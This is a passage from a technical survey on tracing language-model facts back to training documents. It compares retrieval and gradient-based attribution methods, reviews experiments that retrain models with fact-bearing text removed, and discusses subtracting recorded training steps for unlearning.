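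The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses actual retraining. Researchers draw random subsets A₁, …, A_K of the training data, train a model on each and record its loss on the query. They then predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in the subset:

predicted effect of Aₖ = sum of score(z) over all documents z in Aₖ

LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its predictions are no better than chance. Neither LDS nor the tail-patch test measures whether a document states the fact.

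### Word search against gradients

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* made the first quantitative comparison in 2022. Gradient methods and methods based on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) both retrieved supporting documents less precisely than BM25, which doesn't use the model. In the resulting benchmark, as *TRAK* describes it, researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on a set of abstracts, then use each method to look for the abstracts that express a given fact.

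Those early tests were much easier than searching a real training set, because each fact came with only about 300 wrong candidates. Chang and colleagues repeated the test with TRAK and got an MRR of 0.401. When they ran it on all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, its MRR fell to 0.001.

Their main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They searched all of it for 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. A second language model judged whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not support the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did. The table compares TrackStar, their gradient method, with BM25, a text-embedding search called Gecko, and a simpler gradient method that corrects only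 for the optimiser.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | MRR | Average rise in the answer's probability after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Simple gradient product | 1.5% | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 is far better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages that TrackStar finds have about two and a half times as much effect on the model. BM25's task is easy because its query contains both the subject and the correct answer, and a passage that states the fact usually contains both. But BM25 would return the same list for a model that had never trained on C4, so its ranking can't be used to tell what this model learned from those passages. TrackStar's ranking does depend on the model, though the tail-patch test probably exaggerates its advantage over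 BM25.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for documents that influenced a model's answer contributive attribution, and the search for documents that support the answer corroborative attribution. If Oda wants a list of the pages that state her birthplace, she needs corroborative attribution, and BM25 is the better tool. A developer who wants to know why the model answers "Bergen" needs contributive attribution.

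### What the other high-ranking passages contain

TrackStar did best on moderately common facts, whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages. Nearly 40% of its top-ten passages for these facts supported the answer. Another 40% or so named at least part of one of the entities without stating the fact.

Many of these partial matches contain at least part of the answer, as 62% of the top passages did over all the facts. Such passages may make the model more likely to give that answer to any similar question. Other partial matches resemble the question. For example, the top passage for the prompt about where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

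Some passages help a reader infer a fact without stating it. When a prompt asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the first passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. The hospital newsletter is similarly indirect evidence of Oda's birthplace. Chang and colleagues' judging model would not normally count such passages as support, so the 51.5% understates how often TrackStar found relevant evidence.

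A few results were noise. The top passage for Cadillac's home city advertised a podcast about comics. Another high-ranking one repeated a notice about which languages a web page was available in. Chang and colleagues suspect that weakly relevant tokens add up over a long or repetitive passage until they outweigh a single sentence that states the fact.

Researchers also used TrackStar to trace the wrong answers that the model gave to 1,592 of the prompts. For 28.5% of these answers, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, often because more than one answer was correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, where the answer key had "comedian". For most of the others, TrackStar found only partial matches, which suggests that the model was guessing. If a model wrongly says that Oda was born in Oslo, the error may not come from a false document that could be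 deleted.

TrackStar found more supporting passages for larger models, across a range from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more text. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. The trend may continue above 8 billion parameters, but Chang and colleagues did not test larger models.

Gradient methods sometimes beat BM25 at finding supporting documents. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, tested a 1-billion-parameter model on 66 facts with 5,473 candidate documents. The gradient method LESS had a recall at 50 of 0.499, against 0.349 for BM25. They also trained a small text encoder to imitate gradient rankings, which reached 0.460. After 8 minutes of setup, the encoder scored the candidates in about 7 seconds, while LESS took 43 minutes. However, the encoder performs much worse on kinds of text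 it was not trained on.

### A controlled test with invented facts

These studies used different training data, questions and tasks, so it is hard to tell why BM25 won in one and lost in another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT that changes one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents they supplied.

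In the first task, each fact is that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. A language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The questions use a sentence form and input numbers that appear in none of the documents, so the model being tested cannot answer by completing a memorised sentence. In the second task, the model learns rules for a fictional depot. A rule might be to send a suitcase with a red strap to one queue and a suitcase without one to another.

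Yu and colleagues varied N, the number of documents that teach each fact, and measured recall at N, the share of those documents that rank in the top N. The pool of documents grows with N, but this does not by itself make the test harder, because a random ranking would score 0.02 at every N. The table gives the results for 50 invented functions.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
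|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall falls from 0.88 to 0.07 partly because of how much it compresses the gradients. With about 32 times as many numbers per gradient, it still finds half of the documents at N = 50. Yu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps about the same, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only 4 times when there were 50. Recall may therefore have fallen partly because each document had less effect, as well as because other documents taught the same fact.

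The results were worse with distractors, which are one-line documents that copy the form of the question and give the right value for a different function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or below and EK-FAC averaged 0.06, while BM25 still averaged 0.96. No gradient method scored above 0.32 on the depot rules.

### How averaging hides the evidence

The loss on a document is usually the average of the losses on its tokens. Its gradient is therefore the average of the token gradients, and the attribution score is an average of token scores. Suppose Oda's biography has 240 tokens. Five of them state her birthplace and score 1 each, and the rest score 0. The document's score is

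5 / 240 ≈ 0.02

A 12-token sentence about another engineer born in Bergen might contain one token that scores 1. Its average token score is 1/12, or about 0.08, so it ranks above the biography. If the method adds up the token scores instead, the biography ranks higher, with a total of 5 compared to 1 for the sentence. In practice, irrelevant tokens have small positive and negative scores that add noise, and a long document has more of these tokens.

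CATT's distractors are about 12 tokens long, while the documents that teach the facts have around 250, so averaging over all tokens favors the distractors. Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In the setting with distractors and 50 documents per fact, this raised the recall of the plain gradient product from 0.01 to 0.30.

### Why well-learned tokens disappear

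The standard loss itself hides some of the evidence. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The standard loss, called cross-entropy, is

L = −log p, so dL/dp = −1/p

Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds:

M = −log[p / (1 − p)], so dM/dp = −1 / [p(1 − p)]

The first derivative is (1 − p) times the second. Both losses depend on the model's parameters only through p, so the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the same quantity, the gradient of p. This gives

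∇L = (1 − p) ∇M

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the factor 1 − p in cross-entropy leaves a well-learned fact with almost no gradient. This factor also distorts the comparison between tokens in the same document. In Oda's biography, a surprising adjective with a probability of 20% would count 80 times as much as "Bergen" at 99%.

TRAK starts from log-odds gradients, but its factor Q still gives less weight to documents that the model predicts well. In CATT, Q was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the documents that taught the facts, because the model had memorised them, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. This difference alone was enough to rank a distractor first for every question.

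The solution is to use log-odds gradients for the training documents and average only the ten highest token scores. In the test with distractors, log-odds gradients alone raised the recall of the plain gradient product to 0.35, and both changes together raised it to 1.00. Yu and colleagues applied both changes to six methods. Average recall across all tasks and dataset sizes rose by 35 percentage points for TrackStar, the smallest gain, and by 72 for the plain gradient product, the largest.

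Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, had already found a similar problem. Tokens with large gradients dominated their document scores, even when removing those tokens barely changed the model. They rescaled every token's gradient to the same length, which also stops surprising words from counting more than familiar ones. On invented personal details, this raised tracing accuracy by 21% to 74% over the best earlier method, depending on the model. The gain was smaller (3% to 46%) when the document gave only a clue, such as the festival on which someone was born, and the model had to work out the date.

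Log-odds scores are harder to interpret as the effect of removing a document, because training used cross-entropy, under which a token the model already predicts with 99% confidence has little further effect on the model. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested the change by removing the highest-ranked documents from the 2022 benchmark and retraining the model. When they removed the largest number of documents they tried, factual accuracy fell by 8% for TRAK and 30% for EK-FAC with the standard scores, and by 40% and 46% with the new ones. Nearly all of the improvement came from the log-odds gradients, since selecting the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points. So the new scores do identify documents that the model needs, at least in fine-tuning.

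A study of toxic text suggests that averaging is also a problem in pretraining. According to Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to rank a small model's training documents by their contribution to toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. When they instead scored individual tokens, corrected for words common in all text, and penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

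The changes do not solve every problem in CATT. On the depot rules, the best gradient method reached 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00. TrackStar still averaged only 0.13 with distractors, though Yu and colleagues had to leave out its optimiser correction and did not use its query-specific Hessian. The benchmark's design favours BM25, because each function has a unique name and each rule has its own vocabulary. BM25 also takes seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas computing EK-FAC scores and two simpler sets of gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on a graphics processor.

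CATT's setup also differs greatly from pretraining. The answers are one token long, the model learns one task at a time, and there are only thousands of documents. Fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 16 to 30 percentage points. No one has yet shown that the same changes improve a search through hundreds of millions of pretraining passages.

### Predicting the results of retraining

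Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid parameter gradients altogether. Their method works a little like pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples and infers from the pattern of positive pools who is infected:

1. It assigns each training passage to several random subsets.
2. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The adjustment improves predictions on that subset and changes other predictions as little as possible, which imitates extra training on the subset.
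3. It applies every adjustment to the query and records how the loss changes.
4. It finds a small set of passages whose individual scores add up to the changes it recorded.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on models they pretrained on up to 18.2 billion tokens, and measured LDS over 500 queries. The table compares STRIDE with the gradient method LoGra and with TF-IDF, another form of word matching.

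| Parameters | STRIDE | LoGra | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 million | 0.158 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 537 million | 0.179 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| 897 million | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| 1.38 billion | 0.167 | 0.114 | 0.089 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size, and on the largest model it took about 10 hours, where LoGra would have taken 52. Its rank correlation on that model was still weak, at 0.167, and varied widely between queries, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Part of STRIDE's lead comes from training its adjustments to add up as LDS assumes. Without that part of the training, its score on the largest model fell to 0.092, below LoGra's.

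The tail-patch results give no reason for more confidence. Dagli and colleagues compared training on STRIDE's top passages with training on random ones, and the differences in log-probability were all close to zero. By their formula, a negative difference means the random passages helped more, but they treat it as a success.

A passage ranked as influential may have little to do with the fact a model states. When a 7-billion-parameter model completed "The French Revolution began in" with 1789, the two passages that STRIDE ranked highest were about teaching the history of revolutions and about the revolutions in America and Haiti. The published extracts from these passages do not contain the date.

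In another experiment, Dagli and colleagues added copies of mathematics test problems to a model's fine-tuning data, then tried to find the copy of each problem. A text encoder called AirRep found 92% of them. It did about as well whether or not the model had memorised the problem, so it was recognising identical text rather than detecting an effect of training. LoGra placed 62% of the copies among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. In the one model they examined in detail, 15 of the 45 copies were near the top, 12 were near the bottom and 18 were in neither group, so checking only the highest scores would have missed most of the copies.

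### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the documents that influence factual answers with those that influence mathematical reasoning. It examined models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and searched 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining data. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and these documents were mostly different for each question.

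For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. They often demonstrated a method with a formula or computer code, and the same documents tended to influence answers to many problems of the same type. Factual answers are therefore better candidates for tracing, since a fact may depend on a few pages that someone can list. It would be much harder to identify the documents that taught a model to solve equations, and removing them would affect its answers to every problem of that kind.

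### What an exact match shows

*OLMoTrace* (2025) takes the simpler approach of searching the training data for the model's own words. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data is public, and searches all of the trillions of tokens in that data. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes how a closely related tool works. For each token in the response, the tool finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the training data. It scores each run by how rare its tokens are, because common phrases occur in many documents, and then retrieves documents that contain the selected runs. An index of the training data makes this fast. OLMoTrace also merges overlapping matches, so the passage it highlights may not appear in full in any single document.

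A match proves that the wording was in the training data, which is useful evidence in a dispute about copying, but not that the model learned it from the matched document. Many other documents may contain the same words, and the model might have produced them without having seen the matched one. The search also uses only the model's output, so it would return the same matches if a person had written the response.

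The lack of a match proves even less. If Oda's biography says that she "was born in Bergen" and the model calls her "a Bergen native", the tool may find that phrase only on pages about other people. Code has the same problem when its variables and functions are renamed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on such code. The new names split the matching text into shorter pieces that many files shared, and the true source no longer came first. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's MRR was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares many small fragments of the code.

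### The largest models and training sets

As of late 2026, TrackStar's run on the 8-billion-parameter model appears to be the largest published gradient-based search of a complete pretraining set. Researchers have applied attribution to larger models, but only by searching a small part of the data or by matching exact words.

| Work | Largest model, in parameters | Training data searched | Type of search |
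|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens | Gradients |
| *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining* | 35 billion | 2.5 billion tokens | Influence on answers |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | At least 10 million sequences in most analyses | Gradients |
| dattri-LLM | 110 billion | 512 sequences per timed run | Gradients |
| *OLMoTrace* | 32 billion | All of it, several trillion tokens | Exact words |

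Dagli and colleagues also applied STRIDE to a 32-billion-parameter model, but they used its fine-tuning data and reported only individual examples. For the larger models in the table, nobody has measured how often a gradient search of the complete pretraining data finds the documents that state a fact. Measuring this would require retraining on a filtered corpus, as the smaller-scale study *Under the Influence* did, or human labels for a very large number of passages.

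Storage makes it hard to run these searches on larger training sets. Some models with 8 billion parameters are trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 94 times as many as Chang and colleagues searched. At the same number of bytes per token, TrackStar's index would grow from 87 terabytes to about 8,000. Many developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run any of these searches on it.

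## Does a model still learn a fact when the documents stating it are removed?

A list of the pages that state a fact helps remove that fact from a model only if the model learned it from those pages. Researchers can test this by retraining the model without those pages and asking it the same questions. Several groups have done so since 2025. Accuracy usually falls, but the retrained model still learns many of the facts.

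### How a fact builds up over many exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built TrackStar, tracked step by step how models learn facts. They continued the original training of partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but added passages about invented entities. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time.

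After each exposure, the log-probability of the passage's facts rose for a few steps and then fell again as the model trained on other text. Let R(t) be the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak. The decline followed

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Each doubling of the time since the last exposure therefore removes the same share of the gain. For word-for-word recall in the 7-billion-parameter model, halfway through the stages tested, *a* was 0.25 after exact copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Exact copies raised the probability more at first, but by the end of the experiment the probability was similar for both.

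A model can learn a fact in this way only if the next exposure comes before the gain from the last one has disappeared. Chang, Park and colleagues call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts however long they train. Only three pages give evidence of Oda's birthplace, so a real model might never learn it, but the example assumes that the model did.

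In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted a set of invented facts into the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and used it to adjust how often they appeared in the upcoming data. After about 26 million tokens of inserted text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly.

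*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small models entirely on invented biographies to separate knowledge from guessing. Each person had a name and six details, including a birthplace, and no detail could be worked out from the others. The models first learned how common each answer was overall. They then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before learning which details belonged to whom.

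Zucchet and colleagues compared the models with a no-knowledge baseline, the lowest loss a model could reach using only how common each birthplace is, with no information about individuals. A model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people. They also found that as soon as models began to learn about individuals, they became overconfident about people who weren't in their training data. A confident answer about Oda is therefore weak evidence that a model has trained on a page about her.

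In models trained on real text, accuracy rises with the number of sentences that mention both entities of a fact. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted these sentences in English Wikipedia and trained eight small models on the same text. The models chose the right answer for 79% to 89% of facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and for 26% to 33% of the rest. With x as the number of sentences, the fitted curve was

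probability of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

α differed between models and was 0.12 for the best one. For that model, the curve gives 34% at 10 sentences and 49% at 100. At zero it gives 12% for every model, which is better than chance. Christoph and colleagues suggest that the models made educated guesses or used related facts, and that their simple matching missed some relevant sentences. For any of these reasons, a model could also still get a fact right after someone deletes the pages that state it.

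### Replacing documents partway through training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested deletion on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model got wrong at every saved checkpoint up to some point in training, then got right at every checkpoint until a much later one. They returned to the checkpoint just before the change, replaced some of the documents that came next and repeated that stretch of training.

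In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both entities of a fact, such as Paris and France, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. In the other version, they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, and the models no longer learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the models does not explain the result. For Oda, the second version would mean removing every page that names either her or Bergen.

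The models had already trained for at least 1,500 steps on unedited data, some of which probably stated the facts. But this earlier data was the same in both versions, and it wasn't enough to teach the facts when all mentions of the entities were removed from the later data. A possible explanation for both results is that the earlier pages brought the models close to learning the facts, and later pages naming only one of the entities were then enough for the models to learn them. The experiment does not test this directly.

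Nadkarni and colleagues also moved documents that mentioned both entities to an earlier point in training. The models learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. Only a fraction of these documents contained enough information to answer the question.

For exam questions, which often lack a pair of entities to search for, they scored documents with BM25 and DPR, a method that compares text embeddings. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. The table shows accuracy on questions the models had just learned to answer.

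| Model and test | Original documents | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

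BM25 doesn't use the model to choose documents, yet the documents it found clearly mattered to what the model learned. In every row, removing them lowered accuracy more than removing DPR's did, but never down to the baseline. Exploratory runs with 2,000 documents per question gave much the same results, so removing a longer list from the same search would probably not have brought accuracy that low either.

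### Training from scratch on filtered text

A model trained from scratch can't draw on earlier training data. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text in which the names of people, places and organisations were replaced with placeholders such as PERSON184. Their software missed an estimated 10% to 13% of the names. Even so, the models did little better than chance on factual questions when they had no source text to consult. This agrees with the finding that removing all mentions of a fact prevents learning. However, the method also replaces the names in the questions, and no model could answer a question about where an unnamed person was born, so the result probably exaggerates how little the models learned.

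In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the evidence for particular facts and left other names in place. They trained GPT-2-style models on two collections: 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text from Common Corpus, and 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They called a fact supported if its two entities appeared together at least ten times. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question.

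For each supported fact that a model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities by any name they knew of. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions. For example, a filter for Oda's birthplace would remove every sentence with her name but keep most sentences about Bergen. They then trained new models on the remaining text. The table's counts of learned facts come from the published accuracies.

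| Training text | Supported facts | Learned from the full text | Learned from the full text but not the filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | about 113 | 52 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | about 660 | 261 |

Filtering removed 46% and 40% of the facts that the original models had learned, so slightly more than half remained. The losses are only 9% and 8% of all the supported facts, because the original models never learned most of them.

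Even these losses may not all be due to the missing sentences. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, so the filtered models got about 30 and 158 facts right that the original models had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happened because filtering weakened some wrong answers. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model could become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The same competition between answers could also make a model lose a fact. The researchers trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so chance may account for some of the gains and losses.

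Filtering worked better for grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences containing words such as "anymore" and "ever" in negative contexts, then tested whether new models could tell correct uses from incorrect ones. For the model trained on the most text, accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A filter can catch most uses of a few words more easily than it can catch the many different sentences that give evidence for a fact.

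### What influence scores find for the lost facts

The lost facts provide an unusually good test of tracing, because retraining gives at least some evidence of which sentences the model needed. Sindlinger and colleagues tested plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. For each fact, they ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct statement than an incorrect one. On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest. But even with the best method, the share of a fact's top ten sentences that mentioned both its entities was at most 35% for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. The search covered all the sentences removed for the fact and a sample of 5 million others, so searching the full text would probably have been harder.

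In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one entity and 19% mentioned both. Some of the 66% may have been necessary, because the filter had also removed many sentences with a single entity. The strict definition of a correct result therefore understates how many of the needed sentences the methods found. Fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up about 22% of the high-ranking sentences and are harder to justify as results. TrackStar rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight.

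BM25 did worse than the gradient methods on facts in this test, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. The correct and incorrect statements differ only in the answer, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the match with the subject. As a result, BM25 ranks a page that mentions only Bergen about as high as one that mentions both Oda and Bergen. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

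### Earlier training and guesses from names

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can carry over from an earlier stage of training. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text from which they had removed evidence for 500 facts. They tested it with Persian questions that each had five possible answers. In the harder version, the wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other Iranian cities when the question was about someone with a Persian name. In the easier version, the wrong answers were random answers to the same type of question.

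| Persian training text | Accuracy with similar wrong answers | Accuracy with random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| All of it | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences naming both entities | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| With a similar amount of other text removed | 47.2% | 61.4% |

On the harder questions, training on Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. Removing sentences that named both entities cut this gain by about a third, and removing every sentence that named the subject cut it by about two thirds. Removing other text at random made no real difference, so the loss came from the missing evidence rather than from having less training text.

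Oji and colleagues suspect that the sentence filter failed because facts are often spread across several sentences. A page might read: "Oda Brekkhus designs ship engines. She was born in Bergen." Neither sentence names both Oda and Bergen, so the filter would keep both.

Some of the remaining knowledge came from the English stage. After Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence naming the subjects, the model chose the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. The gap was much smaller (27.5% against 24.1%) in the model that had never trained on Persian, so the facts known in English were not simply easier to guess. Knowing a fact in English helped most when its subject was common in the English text. It helped very little for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions there, which would include Oda.

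Comparing results across the different sets of wrong answers shows how much a model can infer from a name. Among Persian-related facts that the same filtered model knew in English, it chose the right Persian answer 55.2% of the time when the wrong answers were random and 25.0% of the time when they were similar. A test that asks whether Oda was born in Bergen, Lima or Nairobi would have the same flaw as the test with random wrong answers, because a model could answer it from her name.

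### Passages that survive as altered copies

The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that deleting exact copies of passages is also an unreliable way to stop a model from completing them. Many of the passages the model could still complete were standard web text, such as genealogy pages that repeat the same paragraph with a different surname. The strictest filter in the experiment prevented nearly all of the completions, but it removed 31% of the training tokens, compared with 0.05% for deleting exact copies. A developer could hardly give up that much data to suppress a set of passages.

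Liu and colleagues then showed that a model can learn a text from altered copies, none of which contains it intact. They took passages of about 1,000 characters, too recent for the models to have trained on, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version they replaced every second token with a random one, choosing different positions in different copies. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original passage word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case often worked too. A filter that looks for matching runs of tokens can miss all of these copies.

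Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an experiment of this kind during pretraining. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, though none had appeared in that form in the training data. They had modified 1.1 billion tokens of that data for the experiment, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens with ordinary web text.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Text that the removal missed probably explains much of why models still learn the facts, because each experiment left a different gap. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced whole documents, which deals with facts stated across several sentences. But they searched for exact names, so they would have missed a page about "O. Brekkhus", and they didn't change the data from earlier in training. Sindlinger and colleagues trained from scratch and looked for alternative names, but removed only single sentences. Their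 filter could have missed sentences that used a pronoun or a description like "the engineer who won this year's prize" instead of a name. Nobody has yet combined whole-document removal, a thorough search for other names and training from scratch in one experiment on particular facts.

There is also direct evidence that the models guess, since their accuracy falls when the wrong answers are as plausible as the right one. Earlier training clearly matters in the Persian experiment, but it cannot explain why models trained from scratch still learned some facts when the documents stating them were removed.

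The hardest explanation to judge is that the model infers the fact from related facts. Nadkarni and colleagues list chains of facts across several documents as a possible cause, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. To do that, researchers would need to know a fact's supporting chains in advance, so that they could remove the direct statements and one link of the chain at a time.

### What a deletion should remove

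These explanations have different consequences for someone who wants a fact deleted. Suppose a developer retrains the model without Oda's biography and the news story, and it still answers "Bergen".

| Why the model still answers "Bergen" | Should the deletion have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| It guesses a large Norwegian city from her name | No. The guess does not depend on her pages |
| It connects the hospital newsletter with pages that place the hospital in Bergen | Only if her request covers what a reader could work out |
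| A page that the search missed calls her "O. Brekkhus, the Bergen-born engineer" | Yes. The page states the fact and belongs in the forget set |
| The developer started from an older model that had trained on the biography | Yes. The biography still affects the weights, so this isn't a true retrained model |

The no-knowledge baseline can help separate guessing from the other causes. Suppose 15% of the Norwegians in the training data come from Bergen. A model that has learned only Oda's nationality should then give "Bergen" a probability of about 15%, a loss of 1.9. If the retrained model gives it 14%, the model probably retains no specific information about her birthplace. If it gives 60%, a loss of 0.5, something in the remaining data or the starting weights probably still connects her with the city.

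The baseline should come from invented people with similar names, because a surname found mainly in western Norway would justify a higher guess. One retrained model is also not enough. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training with the same data in the same order. They attributed this to noise from spreading the work across many processors. If the probability is well above the baseline, the model may be using a missed page or deducing the fact from the newsletter. To find out which, the developer would have to remove the newsletter as well and train again.

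## Can the effect of known documents be subtracted from a trained model?

Suppose a developer has a complete list of the pages about Oda and wants the weights that training would have produced without them. Retraining without those pages produces such weights, but it takes about as much compute as the original run. Some methods that use less compute prepare for later deletions during the original run, so that the developer has less training to repeat. Others start from a finished model and estimate what retraining would have changed.

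### Why subtracting the recorded steps fails

An obvious idea is to record each change to the parameters during training and later subtract the ones that came from the unwanted pages. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed this for image classifiers. Their method works with batches, the small groups of examples that a model trains on together. The developer saves the parameter change from every batch that contains sensitive data, and on request computes

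new parameters = final parameters − sum of the saved changes

Suppose the model in the earlier example trains on only two of the four numbers, first the 10 and then the 2. The estimate θ starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step moves θ from 0 to 5, and the second moves it halfway from 5 to 2, which is 3.5. Subtracting the saved change of 5 gives −1.5, but a model trained only on the 2 would have ended at 1. The subtraction goes too far because it removes part of the effect of the 10 that the step on the 2 had already corrected.

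This error usually grows with the number of later steps. In the earlier example, where 12% of a change remained after 20 further steps, subtracting the whole change would remove about eight times as much as was left. The subtraction is right only in directions with no curvature. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that their result differs from a retrained model, but argue that the difference is small when the deletion affects few batches. The method also undoes what the model learned from every other example in those batches.

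Storage is a further problem for large models. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, one saved change takes up 16 gigabytes, so saving 100,000 of them would take 1.6 petabytes. A developer could save only the changes from batches with data that someone might want deleted, but for web text that could be nearly all of them.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out what a more complete subtraction would require. They approximated the weights after t steps as

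wₜ ≈ w₀ − η · [∇L(x₁, w₀) + … + ∇L(xₜ, w₀)] + C

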